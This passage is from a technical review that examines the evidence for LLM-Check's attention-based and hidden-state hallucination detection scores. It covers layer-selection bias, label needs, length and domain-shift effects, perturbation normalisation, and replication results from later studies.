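The attention score's AUROC of 0.723 is seven standard errors above chance, so layer selection alone can't explain the gap, though it could have inflated the score somewhat. The standard error at this level of performance is about 0.028. If layers 19 to 23 were equally good and had independent errors, picking the best of the five would add about 0.03 on average. Under the same assumptions, picking the best of all 32 layers would add 0.06, leaving a true AUROC of about 0.67.

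The attention score also peaked at similar depths in all three models, which is some evidence that these layers are better. But the models scored the same 334 responses, so the three results aren't independent. If hallucinated and correct responses in this sample differed in style, that difference could affect the scores from all three. The responses also answer at most 200 different queries, so they aren't fully independent of each other, and the true standard errors are probably a little larger than the ones above.

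*LLM-Check* gives no confidence intervals. Sriramanan and colleagues justify this in the conference's checklist by noting that their scores are deterministic. Determinism rules out variation between runs, but a different sample of 334 responses would still give a different AUROC.

### How many labels does a "training-free" score need?

Sriramanan and colleagues respond reasonably to the problem of layer selection by arguing that a user can find a good layer with 5 to 50 labelled pairs. But they tested this on subsets of the same 167 pairs, so some resemblance to the full results was guaranteed. Five pairs is also a very small sample. The standard error of AUROC at chance is 0.19 for 5 pairs, nearly as large as the attention score's lead over chance, and 0.06 for 50. Comparisons between layers are more reliable than these figures suggest, because every layer scores the same answers and some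 of the error cancels. A better test would be to choose the layer on a few pairs and report its AUROC on the rest.

The labels also have to come from the right kind of task, because the best layer can vary between tasks. Sriramanan and colleagues recommend layers 19 to 23 for Llama-2 based on FAVA-Annotation, but they found that even early layers could be best for single sentences from biographies.

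The scores are training-free in that no weights are fitted, but using them well requires labelled answers to choose the layer and threshold and to check whether high or low values indicate an error. I would call this calibration, and it needs far less data than training a classifier. Without labels, someone could still adopt a fixed rule, such as the attention score at layer 21 of Llama-2, and accept whatever performance it has on their data.

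Later papers have made this choice more carefully. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* picks the layer and threshold on a validation set and tests on other answers, so selection did not inflate its result for the attention score, which was at chance level. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) introduces a different attention-based detector, whose stated method includes using small labelled sets to pick at most ten heads.

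### Were the competing methods at their best?

On FAVA-Annotation, the attention score clearly beat every other method that Sriramanan and colleagues tried, though the comparison put several of them at a disadvantage. INSIDE had an AUROC of 0.590, a specially trained FAVA model 0.533, Self-Prompt 0.503 and SelfCheckGPT 0.501. These four methods all used Llama-2-7B or a version of it.

INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT both measure inconsistency among several answers from one model. The responses in FAVA-Annotation came from ChatGPT and Llama-2, but Sriramanan and colleagues drew the 20 extra answers to each query from GPT-3. If GPT-3 consistently answers correctly where Llama-2 was wrong, its answers will agree with each other and INSIDE will not flag Llama-2's error.

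INSIDE also doesn't use the response being tested, so at best it can identify queries that tend to produce errors. Yet its AUROC was slightly higher than the hidden score's with any of the three models, and it detected 22 hallucinated responses at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 20 for the hidden score with Llama-2. The hidden score takes much less computation, but it does use the response, so its failure to detect hallucinations better than INSIDE is a poor sign.

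The FAVA model normally takes five retrieved Wikipedia passages as input, along with the text it is checking. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* reports F1 scores of about 0.80 for detecting sentences with errors when FAVA has these passages. Sriramanan and colleagues tested it on whole responses without references and got an F1 of 0.44. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, but 0.44 may understate how well FAVA works for a user who can retrieve documents.

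Sriramanan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on Llama-2's hidden states, but these had AUROCs of only 0.558 at layer 20 and 0.565 at layer 30. The researchers suggest that the classifiers failed to generalise across the many kinds of hallucination in the data.

A shortage of training data seems at least as likely. The published rates fit a test set of 112 responses, which would leave 222 of the 334 for training. If each response was represented by one Llama-2-7B hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers, the classifier had about 18 times as many inputs as training examples. Even a simple linear classifier can then fit almost any set of labels perfectly without learning a pattern that applies to new responses. With 56 test responses per class, the standard error is about 0.055, so these results also don't rule out a moderately useful classifier. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) later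 trained classifiers on the log-determinants of individual attention heads and did much better than the attention score on the same questions.

Combining the hidden, attention and output measures in a logistic regression didn't help either. In a preliminary experiment on FAVA-Annotation, it did no better than the attention score alone. A lack of data may again be the cause, although that explanation is less convincing with only a handful of inputs.

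### Sentences from biographies

The SelfCheckGPT dataset has 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, and 1,392 of them (73%) contain errors. Because the classes are unbalanced, Sriramanan and colleagues followed the original evaluation and reported the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that contain errors as the threshold for flagging varies. Random scores would get 0.73, the share of all sentences that contain errors.

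The attention score reached 0.80 with both Llama-2 and Llama-3, about a quarter of the way from chance (0.728) to a perfect score. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 9% of the sentences with errors. SelfCheckGPT was at chance with Llama-2 and reached 0.751 with Llama-3. *LLM-Check* gives no result for the hidden score.

SelfCheckGPT prompts a model to judge whether each extra answer supports the sentence, and its developers got their best results with GPT-3 as the judge. Sriramanan and colleagues suspect that this inflated the results, because similar models wrote and judged the text. But Llama-2-7B, the judge in their own experiment, may simply be bad at the task. The experiment shows that Llama-2-7B's attention maps are more useful than its judgments, but not how the attention score compares with consistency checking by a capable model.

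Putting the extra answers into the prompt and averaging the resulting attention scores gave 0.795 with Llama-2 and 0.785 with Llama-3. This was slightly worse than the plain attention score and took more computation.

### Summaries of news articles

RAGTruth tests whether a text is faithful to a source. Sriramanan and colleagues used its news summaries, in which human annotators had marked unsupported passages, and scored every summary with Llama-2-7B. The table gives the AUROCs by the model that wrote the summaries. The class sizes are inferred from the published true-positive rates. For GPT-4, the rates of 3.7% and 7.41% correspond to 1 and 2 out of 27. The last column gives the AUROC that the best of 32 layers would reach on average if their scores were independent and uninformative.

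| Author of the summaries | Summaries per class | Hidden score | Attention score | Best of 32 useless layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 221 | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.557 |
| Llama-2-13B | 145 | 0.597 | 0.601 | 0.570 |
| Llama-2-70B | 101 | 0.593 | 0.600 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0.619 | 0.635 | 0.664 |
| Mistral-7B | 193 | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.561 |

Real layers are correlated, so the last column overstates what selection alone would produce, and a result below it doesn't prove that a score is useless. But none of these results is far enough above it to be convincing. Across the four models other than Llama-2-7B, the attention score averaged 0.583 and window entropy 0.546. Window entropy doesn't depend on a choice of layer, so some of that small gap probably comes from choosing the best of 32 layers for the attention score.

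Sriramanan and colleagues observe that detection was better for summaries by larger models. The GPT-4 part of this trend could easily be noise, because the standard error is 0.08 with 27 GPT-4 summaries in each class. The increase from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B is also only about 1.3 times its standard error.

The scores were close to their worst on Llama-2-7B's own summaries, where the same model wrote and read the text. If a model is sensitive to its own errors, the scores should work best in this setting, because exactly the same information is available to it in both steps. *LLM-Check* highlights the hidden score's F1 of 0.615 here as the highest of any method, but flagging every summary would have given an F1 of 0.667.

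One possible reason for the weak results is that a news article is usually much longer than its summary, so the article's tokens dominate both scores. Scoring only the summary might work better, but *LLM-Check* does not test this.

### Errors inserted on purpose

The last dataset has 250 pairs of texts from FAVA's training data. Each pair contains an accurate text and a version of it into which a language model has inserted errors. The prompt includes reference passages, as in the "Big Al" example. The table again gives AUROCs.

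| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.742 | 0.735 |
| Window entropy | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Entropy over the whole answer | 0.744 | 0.792 |
| Attention score | 0.696 | 0.719 |
| Hidden score | 0.514 | not reported |

The output measures did better here. With Llama-2, window entropy detected 34% of the altered texts at a 5% false-positive rate, while the attention score detected 12%. Sriramanan and colleagues point out that inserting errors may disturb the probabilities of the text as a whole. This is plausible, because a model that hallucinates writes words it considers likely, whereas an editor told to insert a mistake may choose words that fit badly with the rest. The references also make the correct words easy to predict. High entropy is therefore a better clue here than on FAVA-Annotation, where the same measure was barely above chance.

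The hidden score's 0.514 is the best result from any layer of Llama-2. A long prompt may again partly explain the low score. Both texts in a pair share a prompt, but the AUROC mostly compares texts from different pairs, and differences between their prompts can outweigh the effect of a few altered words. Counting how often the altered text scored higher than its own accurate version would have avoided this problem.

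### Results by type of error

Sriramanan and colleagues also split FAVA-Annotation by type of error and scored each part using a balanced set of responses. An entity error is a wrong name, date or similar detail. A relation error is a wrong connection between things, often expressed by a verb. Invented content describes something that doesn't exist.

| Type of error | Responses | Hidden score | Attention score | Best output measure |
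|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 374 | 0.679 | 0.646 | 0.601 |
| Relation | 50 | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.581 |
| Invented | 120 | 0.805 | 0.752 | 0.690 |
| Subjective | 182 | 0.563 | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Unverifiable | 174 | 0.633 | 0.678 | 0.602 |

The hidden score's AUROC of 0.805 on invented content is the highest that *LLM-Check* reports for either score. Even with only 60 responses per class and a free choice of layer, it is far too high to be due to chance. Its lead over the attention score is less certain, because each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. But at a 5% false-positive rate, the attention score detects more of the 60 invented responses than the hidden score does, 19 compared with 10. The relation results are very weak evidence because they rest on only 25 responses per class.

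These figures are hard to reconcile with the main result. The hidden score averages about 0.66 across the five types and the attention score about 0.67, weighted by the number of responses. On the mixed set of 334 responses, however, the hidden score reached only 0.584 and the attention score 0.723.

The two analyses can't have used exactly the same responses, since the entity comparison alone includes 187 in each class. *LLM-Check* doesn't specify whether the comparison responses for one type of error were free of other types. Some responses contain several types of error and may be counted more than once. There are also no results for whole sentences that contradict the evidence, although FAVA includes that type. The attention score's large lead on the mixed set seems to depend partly on which responses were included.

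## Which kinds of error do the scores respond to?

It is hard to tell from natural responses which errors a score responds to, because one response may contain several kinds of error and may also differ from correct responses in length and style. In a more controlled study, presented at a 2025 ICML workshop, Yeats and colleagues wrote responses from a template so they could change one property of a correct response. Most of these changes concern the form of the response, unlike the FAVA error types, which describe the content of a mistake.

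### Five ways to spoil a correct response

The dataset has 550 questions with numerical answers. Of these, 400 ask for the product of two numbers between 40 and 59, 70 ask for the year of a historical event, and 80 ask how many times a word appears in a list that repeats it 3 to 12 times. Every correct response quotes the question before answering it, as in 'The answer to "What is 46 × 53?" is 2438.' Yeats and colleagues fed each prompt and response through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with teacher forcing.

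Each kind of fault has three levels of severity. The table describes the most severe level.

| Fault | Change to the correct text |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | The number is off by 100 to 999 for products, 21 to 50 for years or 3 for counts |
| Under-confident | The word "not" comes before the number |
| Irrelevant | The prompt asks a question from another subject |
| Incoherent | The response appears four times, with a wrong number in the first three |
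| Incomplete | The response stops after 70% of its length, followed by an end-of-text token |

Two of these labels are misleading. The milder levels of under-confidence use "probably" and "maybe", but the strongest uses "not", which denies the correct answer. An irrelevant response is still a true statement, because only the prompt has changed, so a score can detect irrelevance without being sensitive to falsehood.

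As in *LLM-Check*, all the AUROCs are the best from any of 32 layers, so they are somewhat too high.

### Wrong numbers

The table gives the AUROCs for the smallest and largest numerical errors. The last row pools the three subjects, using 75 multiplication questions and all the questions from the other two.

| Subject | Hidden score | Attention score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
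| History | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Counting | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| All three | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.56 |

Both scores detected larger errors better than smaller ones. The hidden score worked best on multiplication and was practically useless on counting, where the best of 32 uninformative layers could easily reach its 0.53 by chance. The attention score did better than the hidden score on large errors in history and counting.

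These results are the study's cleanest evidence about how the scores respond to falsehood, because changing a number hardly changes the length of the text. Llama is a causal model, so the correct and incorrect versions can differ internally only at the number and the full stop after it. Both scores average this difference over the whole text, which makes detection difficult.

The AUROC compares this small effect with the ordinary variation between questions. Multiplication questions differ only in their two numbers, so little variation hides the effect. Counting questions vary much more because the list of repeated words appears in both the prompt and the response.

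For example, suppose the shortest counting text has 60 tokens. If each word is one token, the longest list adds nine tokens to the prompt and nine to the response, for a total of 78. If attention is spread evenly, the added length lowers the attention score by 0.25. If a wrong number doubled the self-attention weights of two tokens in the 60-token text, the score would rise by only 0.023.

### Changes to the form of the response

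The scores responded much more strongly to most of the other faults. These are the AUROCs for the most severe level, with all three subjects pooled.

| Fault | Hidden score | Attention score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" before the number | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Irrelevant | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Incoherent | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Incomplete | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

The irrelevance results probably reflect copying, since only the correct responses quote the prompt's question. Quoting it should lower the hidden score as well as the attention score, because the hidden states of the quoted text stay close to the span of the prompt's hidden states.

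Length is a less likely explanation here. The replacement prompt for a multiplication response comes from history or counting, where the questions are longer, and longer texts tend to have lower attention scores. Yet the attention score detected irrelevance in multiplication with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the quotation from the correct responses, leaving only "The answer is 2438", would test whether the score can still detect irrelevant responses.

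For incoherent responses, both scores nearly always ranked the contradictory text as more trustworthy than the correct one, at every layer. Reversing the scores would catch these responses but would make the scores worse than chance on incorrect, irrelevant and incomplete ones. One could instead flag scores that are unusually high or low, as Sriramanan and colleagues suggest for measures based on output probabilities. But that would probably also flag correct texts that are long or repetitive.

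### Do the extremes come from length and repetition?

Yeats and colleagues conclude that different measures capture different types of hallucination, with matrix entropy suited to incoherence and the other two to incompleteness. A simpler explanation is that the measures respond to length and repetition, since incoherent responses are long and repetitive while incomplete ones are short. This explanation is an inference from the formulas and the design of the dataset, and they did not test it.

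The attention score shows the effect of length most directly. Suppose a correct text has 50 tokens, of which 20 are the response. An incoherent version with four copies of the response has 110 tokens, and an incomplete version that stops 70% of the way through the response has 44 (ignoring the end-of-text token). With evenly spread attention, the score is −2.97 for the correct text, −3.73 for the incoherent one and −2.85 for the incomplete one. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but copying should lower the incoherent text's score further.

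Even a difference of 0.12 between the correct and incomplete texts can be enough to tell them apart when the correct texts are nearly identical. In multiplication, both scores detected incomplete responses with an AUROC of 0.99. In counting, where length varies more, the AUROC was 0.86 for the hidden score and 0.93 for the attention score.

Repetition can lower the hidden score while raising matrix entropy. For example, four tokens with perpendicular hidden states of norm 1 have a hidden score of 0 and a matrix entropy of 1.39. If each token instead appears twice, with one copy displaced by 0.1 in a new direction and the other by 0.1 in the opposite direction, the Gram matrix has four eigenvalues of 2 and four of 0.02. The hidden score falls to −1.61 because half of its terms now come from the small eigenvalues. These eigenvalues have little weight in matrix entropy, which rises slightly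 to 1.44.

Length also affects matrix entropy directly, since the maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens. Skean and colleagues found that longer prompts had higher entropy in Pythia 410M, although entropy rose more slowly after they normalised for length. Incomplete responses should therefore have lower matrix entropy, and they did. For incoherent responses, the added length seems to outweigh any reduction in entropy from repetition.

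One could test the incoherence result by comparing four copies of the correct response, all with the same correct number, with four contradictory copies. If both versions have similarly low scores, the scores are responding to repetition, not contradiction. For incompleteness, one could compare each unfinished response with a complete, correct response of the same number of tokens. Both should end with the same end-of-text token, because that token could affect the scores.

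Length may matter less for ordinary answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that a log-determinant measure taken from LLM-Check had correlations with answer length of −0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.31 for Mistral-7B, much weaker than the 0.83 and 0.89 for the EigenScore. A weak correlation across varied answers is still compatible with a strong length effect in a template where almost everything else stays constant. The log-determinant correlations also have opposite signs in the two models, which is another reason to check each model separately.

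Two other detection studies control for length in natural answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides responses into four groups by length and reports the AUROC within each. Its trained detector, which is unrelated to the log-determinant scores, had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measures how strongly a confidence score correlates with length after removing the effect of correctness. The correlation nearly disappeared on one set of questions, which suggests that the score was not simply measuring length, but a correlation of −0.18 remained for Llama on another set. Either method would also work for the hidden and attention scores.

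### When the subject changes

Pooling the three subjects made wrong numbers much harder to detect. For the largest errors, the hidden score's AUROC fell from 0.92 on multiplication to 0.57 on the mixed set, and the attention score's fell from 0.86 to 0.60. Yeats and colleagues attribute this to domain shift, meaning that a score's usual level changes with the type of question. A correct answer in one subject can score higher than a wrong answer in another, so no single threshold works for both.

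The choice of layer probably adds to the problem. Wrong products were easiest to detect at layers 30 and 31 (numbered from zero), while most of the best results for history and counting came from layers 14 to 16. A detector that uses one layer for all questions can't use the best layer for each type, even if it corrects for the different score levels.

Sriramanan and colleagues, by contrast, took similar mean attention scores on three of the sources in FAVA-Annotation as evidence that the score is consistent across domains. The means were −4.97 for instruction-following prompts, −4.94 for Open Assistant and −5.12 for WebNLG.

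However, whether a difference of 0.18 is small depends on how far apart the scores of true and false texts are. Suppose false texts score 0.2 higher on average, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The AUROC is then 0.76 within one source, and mixing two sources whose means differ by 0.18 lowers it only to 0.74. If the gap and the standard deviation are both 0.05, the AUROC within one source is still 0.76, but mixing the sources lowers it to 0.64. *LLM-Check* doesn't report the spread of the scores or the AUROC for each source, so the means alone don't establish consistency.

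Both findings may be right about their own data. The FAVA-Annotation sources could be fairly similar, while multiplication questions and lists of repeated words are very different. A general-purpose chatbot has to deal with both kinds of variation.

Domain shift affected the attention score the least. Yeats and colleagues suggest this is because the softmax normalises the attention weights, whereas the hidden score also depends on the scale of the hidden states. This is plausible, but the softmax doesn't remove the effect of length, and 0.60 is still a poor result.

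Other kinds of detectors have the same problem. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, reports that a method based on text embeddings had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.99 within one domain but 0.50 across domains. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) describes poor generalisation across domains as a basic limitation of trained hallucination detectors. Replacing the log-determinant with a trained classifier therefore might not solve the problem.

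### Comparing a response with altered copies of itself

Yeats and colleagues propose a correction called perturbation normalisation. It takes a response and makes k copies with different answers, then measures how unusual the original's score is among them. In their experiments k was six, and the copies added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the stated number. If f is the original's score and $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are the scores of the copies, the normalised score is

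$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-\mu)^2}},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i$$

For example, suppose a response scores −5.03 and its copies score −5.02, −5.01, −5.00, −5.00, −4.99 and −4.98. The copies' scores have a mean of −5.00 and a standard deviation of about 0.013, so the normalised score is about −2.3. If the response were about another subject and all seven scores were 2 higher, the normalised score would be the same. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, but a wrong answer generally should not.

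The correction works well here because most of the text is identical in all seven versions. Both scores are sums over tokens divided by m. If the altered numbers have as many tokens as the original, the contribution of everything before the number cancels in f − μ, and the division by m cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The corrected score then depends only on the number and the tokens after it, so differences in prompt length and wording no longer obscure the effect of a wrong number.

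Normalisation raised the hidden score's AUROC on the smallest errors in the mixed set from 0.56 to 0.96, and the attention score's from 0.55 to 0.89. Normalised matrix entropy also reached 0.96. These results also come from the best layers, layer 30 for the hidden score and layer 31 for the attention score, but choosing a layer can't account for gains this large. Normalisation also improved detection within individual subjects.

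This is good evidence that a correct number leaves a distinctive trace in the model, as Sriramanan and colleagues had hypothesised. The raw scores detect this trace poorly because other things affect them much more.

The test is easier than most real uses would be, though. In about two thirds of the smallest errors, one of the six altered copies contains the correct answer. For example, every wrong count at this level is off by one, so adding or subtracting one gives the correct count. The wrong answer can then be compared with a correct one, which someone checking a name or an explanation usually wouldn't have. These correct copies can't explain the whole result, because the normalised hidden score also separated the largest errors well, and none of their copies can be correct.

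The study also does not compare the scores with the probability that the model assigns to the stated number. The forward pass already provides this probability, which might detect wrong products and dates just as well, so it is unclear whether the log-determinant adds anything to the model's ordinary output.

Normalisation also makes the scores much less convenient to use. Someone has to locate the answer in the response (Yeats and colleagues suggest using another language model for this) and then choose suitable alternatives. Choosing alternatives is easy for a year but much harder for a claim about why a war began. With six alternatives per claim, a response containing 20 claims would need 120 altered copies.

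For each response with one answer to check, the model now has to process seven versions instead of one. This should still be much faster than sampling new answers, since the model doesn't have to generate any text. A program could also store the internal values for the shared beginning and recompute only from the altered number onward. That would save a lot of computation when the answer comes at the end, as in the template, but less when a doubtful claim comes early in a long text.

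*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) provides some support for using perturbations when the subject changes. It trains a detector on how a model's hidden states change under perturbation. One version, trained on trivia questions, had an AUROC of 0.96 on trivia and 0.85 on reading comprehension for Mistral, and 0.90 and 0.73 for Qwen. Both reading comprehension results are well above chance, but the drops are large enough that the detector would still need checking before use on a new kind of question.

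## Do the results hold for other models, datasets and labels?

Other groups have mostly found both scores weaker than *LLM-Check* did. The attention score, which reached an AUROC of 0.72 on long responses, was barely better than chance on short answers to factual questions, and neither score worked on long chains of reasoning. However, the attention score reached 0.88 on one benchmark.

### Short answers to factual questions

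In the largest test, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5) answer questions from six datasets as briefly as possible. The datasets range from 817 questions in TruthfulQA to 10,000 in HaluEval. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and marked it as correct or hallucinated. The researchers discarded refusals and set aside 20% of each dataset for testing.

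The attention score, summed over all heads and layers, had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.59 across the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Reversing the score would help little, since it would raise the lowest AUROC only to 0.51.

They then used each head's log-determinant as a separate input to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each input. It scored 0.69 to 0.85 on the test questions. A classifier that used Laplacian eigenvalues scored even higher in 17 of the 18 combinations.

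| Input | Use of labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinants summed over all heads and layers | None | 0.540 |
| Log-determinants summed over the heads of the best layer | Choosing the layer | 0.642 |
| Separate log-determinants from the best layer | Choosing the layer and training | 0.772 |
| Separate log-determinants from all layers | Training | 0.848 |
| Largest Laplacian eigenvalues from all layers | Training | 0.872 |

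Some heads evidently carry useful information that the sum loses. Weak heads alone would not cause this loss. If each of the model's 1,024 heads had an AUROC of 0.53, all in the same direction and with independent, normally distributed errors, their sum would have an AUROC of 0.99.

The heads may instead respond to false answers in opposite directions and cancel out in the sum. They may also share a source of variation, such as text length, that summing can't average away, or a few heads with widely varying scores may dominate the sum. A logistic regression can correct for all these problems by giving heads negative, small or offsetting weights, so its success doesn't show which one matters most.

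The significant differences in 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads on TriviaQA don't settle the question either. With about 8,000 questions, split fairly evenly between correct and hallucinated answers, a head's difference is significant at an AUROC of only about 0.513.

The Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for the log-determinants. This gap is hard to interpret because Binkowski and colleagues treated the ten largest eigenvalues from each head as separate examples, which gave the Laplacian test ten times as many data points. The gap was much wider on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about text passages, where the log-determinants differed in 40% of heads and the Laplacian eigenvalues in 87%.

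### Is the classifier detecting false answers or hard questions?

The trained classifier may be learning to recognise hard questions, which models get wrong more often, instead of false answers. Its attention maps cover both the prompt, which contains five worked examples, and the answer, which is usually a few words. The prompt's self-attention weights don't depend on the answer.

That would still be useful for deciding which answers to check, but it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Training a classifier on the prompt's log-determinants alone would test this explanation. If it did nearly as well as the original classifier, the answer would be adding little to the prediction.

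Tests across datasets fit either explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on the log-determinants from TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.79 on NQ-Open, the same as one trained on NQ-Open itself. Both datasets consist of factual questions without a source text, so they may share signs of difficulty as well as signs of error. On CoQA and TruthfulQA, the TriviaQA classifier had an AUROC of only about 0.57, while classifiers trained on those datasets reached 0.76 and 0.81.

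Binkowski and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to mathematical word problems and to the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo. In most settings, their classifier based on attention sinks outperformed the other attention-based detectors, including the attention score and a classifier trained on separate log-determinants.

### The hidden score against the D-Score

Raimondi and colleagues compared the hidden score with their D-Score, which counts the singular values within a fixed factor of the largest. The table gives the AUROCs from each model's best layer.

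| Dataset | Scoring model | Hidden score | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation | Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 |
| FAVA-Annotation | Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 |
| FAVA-Annotation | Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-2-7B | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-3-8B | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Vicuna-7B | 0.519 | 0.602 |

Only the last two rows seem to contain new evidence about the hidden score. The other four values match those in *LLM-Check*, and the comparison repeats the apparent copying error in that paper's output measures for Llama-3. The FAVA results are therefore not an independent replication.

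The new hidden-score results are weak, with AUROCs of 0.550 and 0.519. The published true-positive rates are consistent with a sample of 241 hallucinated summaries. With 241 summaries in each class, the best of 32 independent layers that were no better than chance would have an AUROC of about 0.55 on average, which neither result exceeds.

The D-Score did better in every row, although it had an extra setting to tune, the cutoff τ. Lucky settings probably don't fully explain this, because many neighbouring combinations of layer and τ gave similar results for Llama-3 on FAVA-Annotation. However, the comparison leaves out the attention score. On FAVA-Annotation, the attention score did better in *LLM-Check* than the D-Score does here, with all three models.

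Raimondi and colleagues also tested whether detection improves for errors the model can recognise. They prompted each model to judge whether each FAVA response was hallucinated, then removed the hallucinated responses it missed. If the hidden score reflects a conflict with the model's stored knowledge, it should detect hallucinations better among the remaining responses.

The evidence for this is mixed. The hidden score rose from 0.571 to 0.622 with Llama-3 and from 0.582 to 0.596 with Vicuna, but fell from 0.584 to 0.563 with Llama-2. Even the largest change, with Llama-3, could easily be due to chance, because that subset had only 118 responses.

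### Long chains of reasoning

The attention score was no better than chance on the reasoning model in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, and neither was the hidden score, with an AUROC of 0.50 ± 0.05. (The results list the hidden score as "Spectral Entropy", but the method description matches a centred version of the hidden score.)

At the chosen threshold, the hidden score caught 92% of the hallucinations, but the published accuracy and F1 score imply that it flagged about 80% of all texts, including more than two thirds of the correct ones.

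Other methods could detect hallucinations in the same material. SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.71, and semantic entropy, which samples many answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.85. SelfCheckGPT took hours and semantic entropy took days, while the two log-determinant scores took minutes.

Length probably did little to help the scores detect hallucinations here. On questions without planted errors, hallucinated cases had longer reasoning than correct ones but shorter final answers. The average totals were almost equal, at about 1,620 and 1,650 tokens, so a score that covered both the reasoning and the answer could not have separated the two groups by length alone.

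### Answers from other models in six domains

Volodichev and colleagues tested the attention score on HaluBench, which combines six datasets. They used Qwen3-8B as a proxy model, giving it questions, source texts and existing answers. They averaged only over answer tokens and chose one layer using about 150 labelled examples per dataset. The table gives the AUROCs when those examples came from the tested dataset and when they came from the other five.

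| Dataset | Layer chosen on the same dataset | Layer chosen on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| RAGTruth (retrieved documents) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CovidQA (research on COVID-19) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Each dataset had only 138 to 166 test examples, so most of these figures are uncertain by about ±0.09, but the 0.88 on HaluEval is still far above chance. The best layer seems to differ between datasets. The layer chosen on HaluEval gave 0.50 on PubMedQA, and the layer chosen on CovidQA gave 0.59 on HaluEval.

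The attention score averaged an AUROC of 0.62 when its layer was chosen on the same dataset and 0.57 when it was chosen on the other five. RAUQ, the detector based on attention to the preceding token, averaged 0.66 without labels. No tested method exceeded 0.53 on FinanceBench.

Volodichev and colleagues also considered the log self-attention weight as an input for a trained detector. It was one of 22 candidates, all averaged over a set of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what followed it. They removed candidates one at a time, using Qwen3-4B and training data from the TRIVIA+ benchmark, and kept seven. The log self-attention weight was one of those removed.

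This is only weak evidence against the attention score. The search can drop a feature because others carry the same information, and the seven features it kept include the weight on the first token, which directly affects how much attention is left for a token to place on itself. Induction heads are also poorly suited to testing self-attention, because their function is to attend to other tokens. The search discarded the features behind RAUQ and another published detector too.

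### Why the results differ so much

The experiments differ in several ways, but the published numbers rule out some explanations for the gap between the 0.72 result on FAVA-Annotation and the near-chance results on short answers.

**The choice of layer** accounts for about a third of the gap. *LLM-Check* reports results for the best layer, while Binkowski and colleagues (2025) sum over all layers in their main results. Across their 18 combinations, the attention score's average AUROC was 0.54 with all layers and 0.60 with the best layer for each combination. The fairer comparison is therefore between 0.72 and 0.60.

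Even that 0.60 may depend little on the model's knowledge. In 7 of the 18 combinations, the best layer was the first. The first layer computes its attention weights before tokens have exchanged any information, so those weights depend only on the tokens in the text and their positions. A score from that layer can reflect an unusual name or a long question, but not whether the model represents an answer as false.

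**Errors in the labels** can't explain the gap. Human annotators labelled FAVA-Annotation, while GPT-4o-mini labelled the short answers. If the classes are balanced and a share e of the labels in each is wrong at random, a true AUROC of A appears as

$$0.5+(1-2e)(A-0.5)$$

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a true score of 0.72 would appear as 0.68. About 27% would have to be wrong for it to appear as 0.60. At that error rate, no detector could appear to exceed 0.73 unless the errors followed a pattern it could learn, but the Laplacian classifier reached 0.89 on TriviaQA with the same kind of labels.

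The datasets also define hallucination differently. FAVA's labels include opinions and unverifiable claims, while a trivia answer is labeled wrong if it doesn't match the reference. The attention score may be responding partly to the style of opinionated or vague writing, which is mostly absent from short trivia answers.

**The length of the answer relative to the prompt** probably matters a great deal. If a prompt has 130 tokens and its answer has four, doubling every self-attention weight in the answer raises the attention score by only 0.02. Making the question ten tokens longer lowers the score by 0.07 if attention is evenly spread, which would easily hide the effect of the answer. With a 30-token prompt and a 270-token answer, the same doubling would raise the score by 0.62.

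Averaging only over the answer avoids this dilution, but it isn't enough. Volodichev and colleagues did this on HaluBench and still found AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.59 on four of the six datasets.

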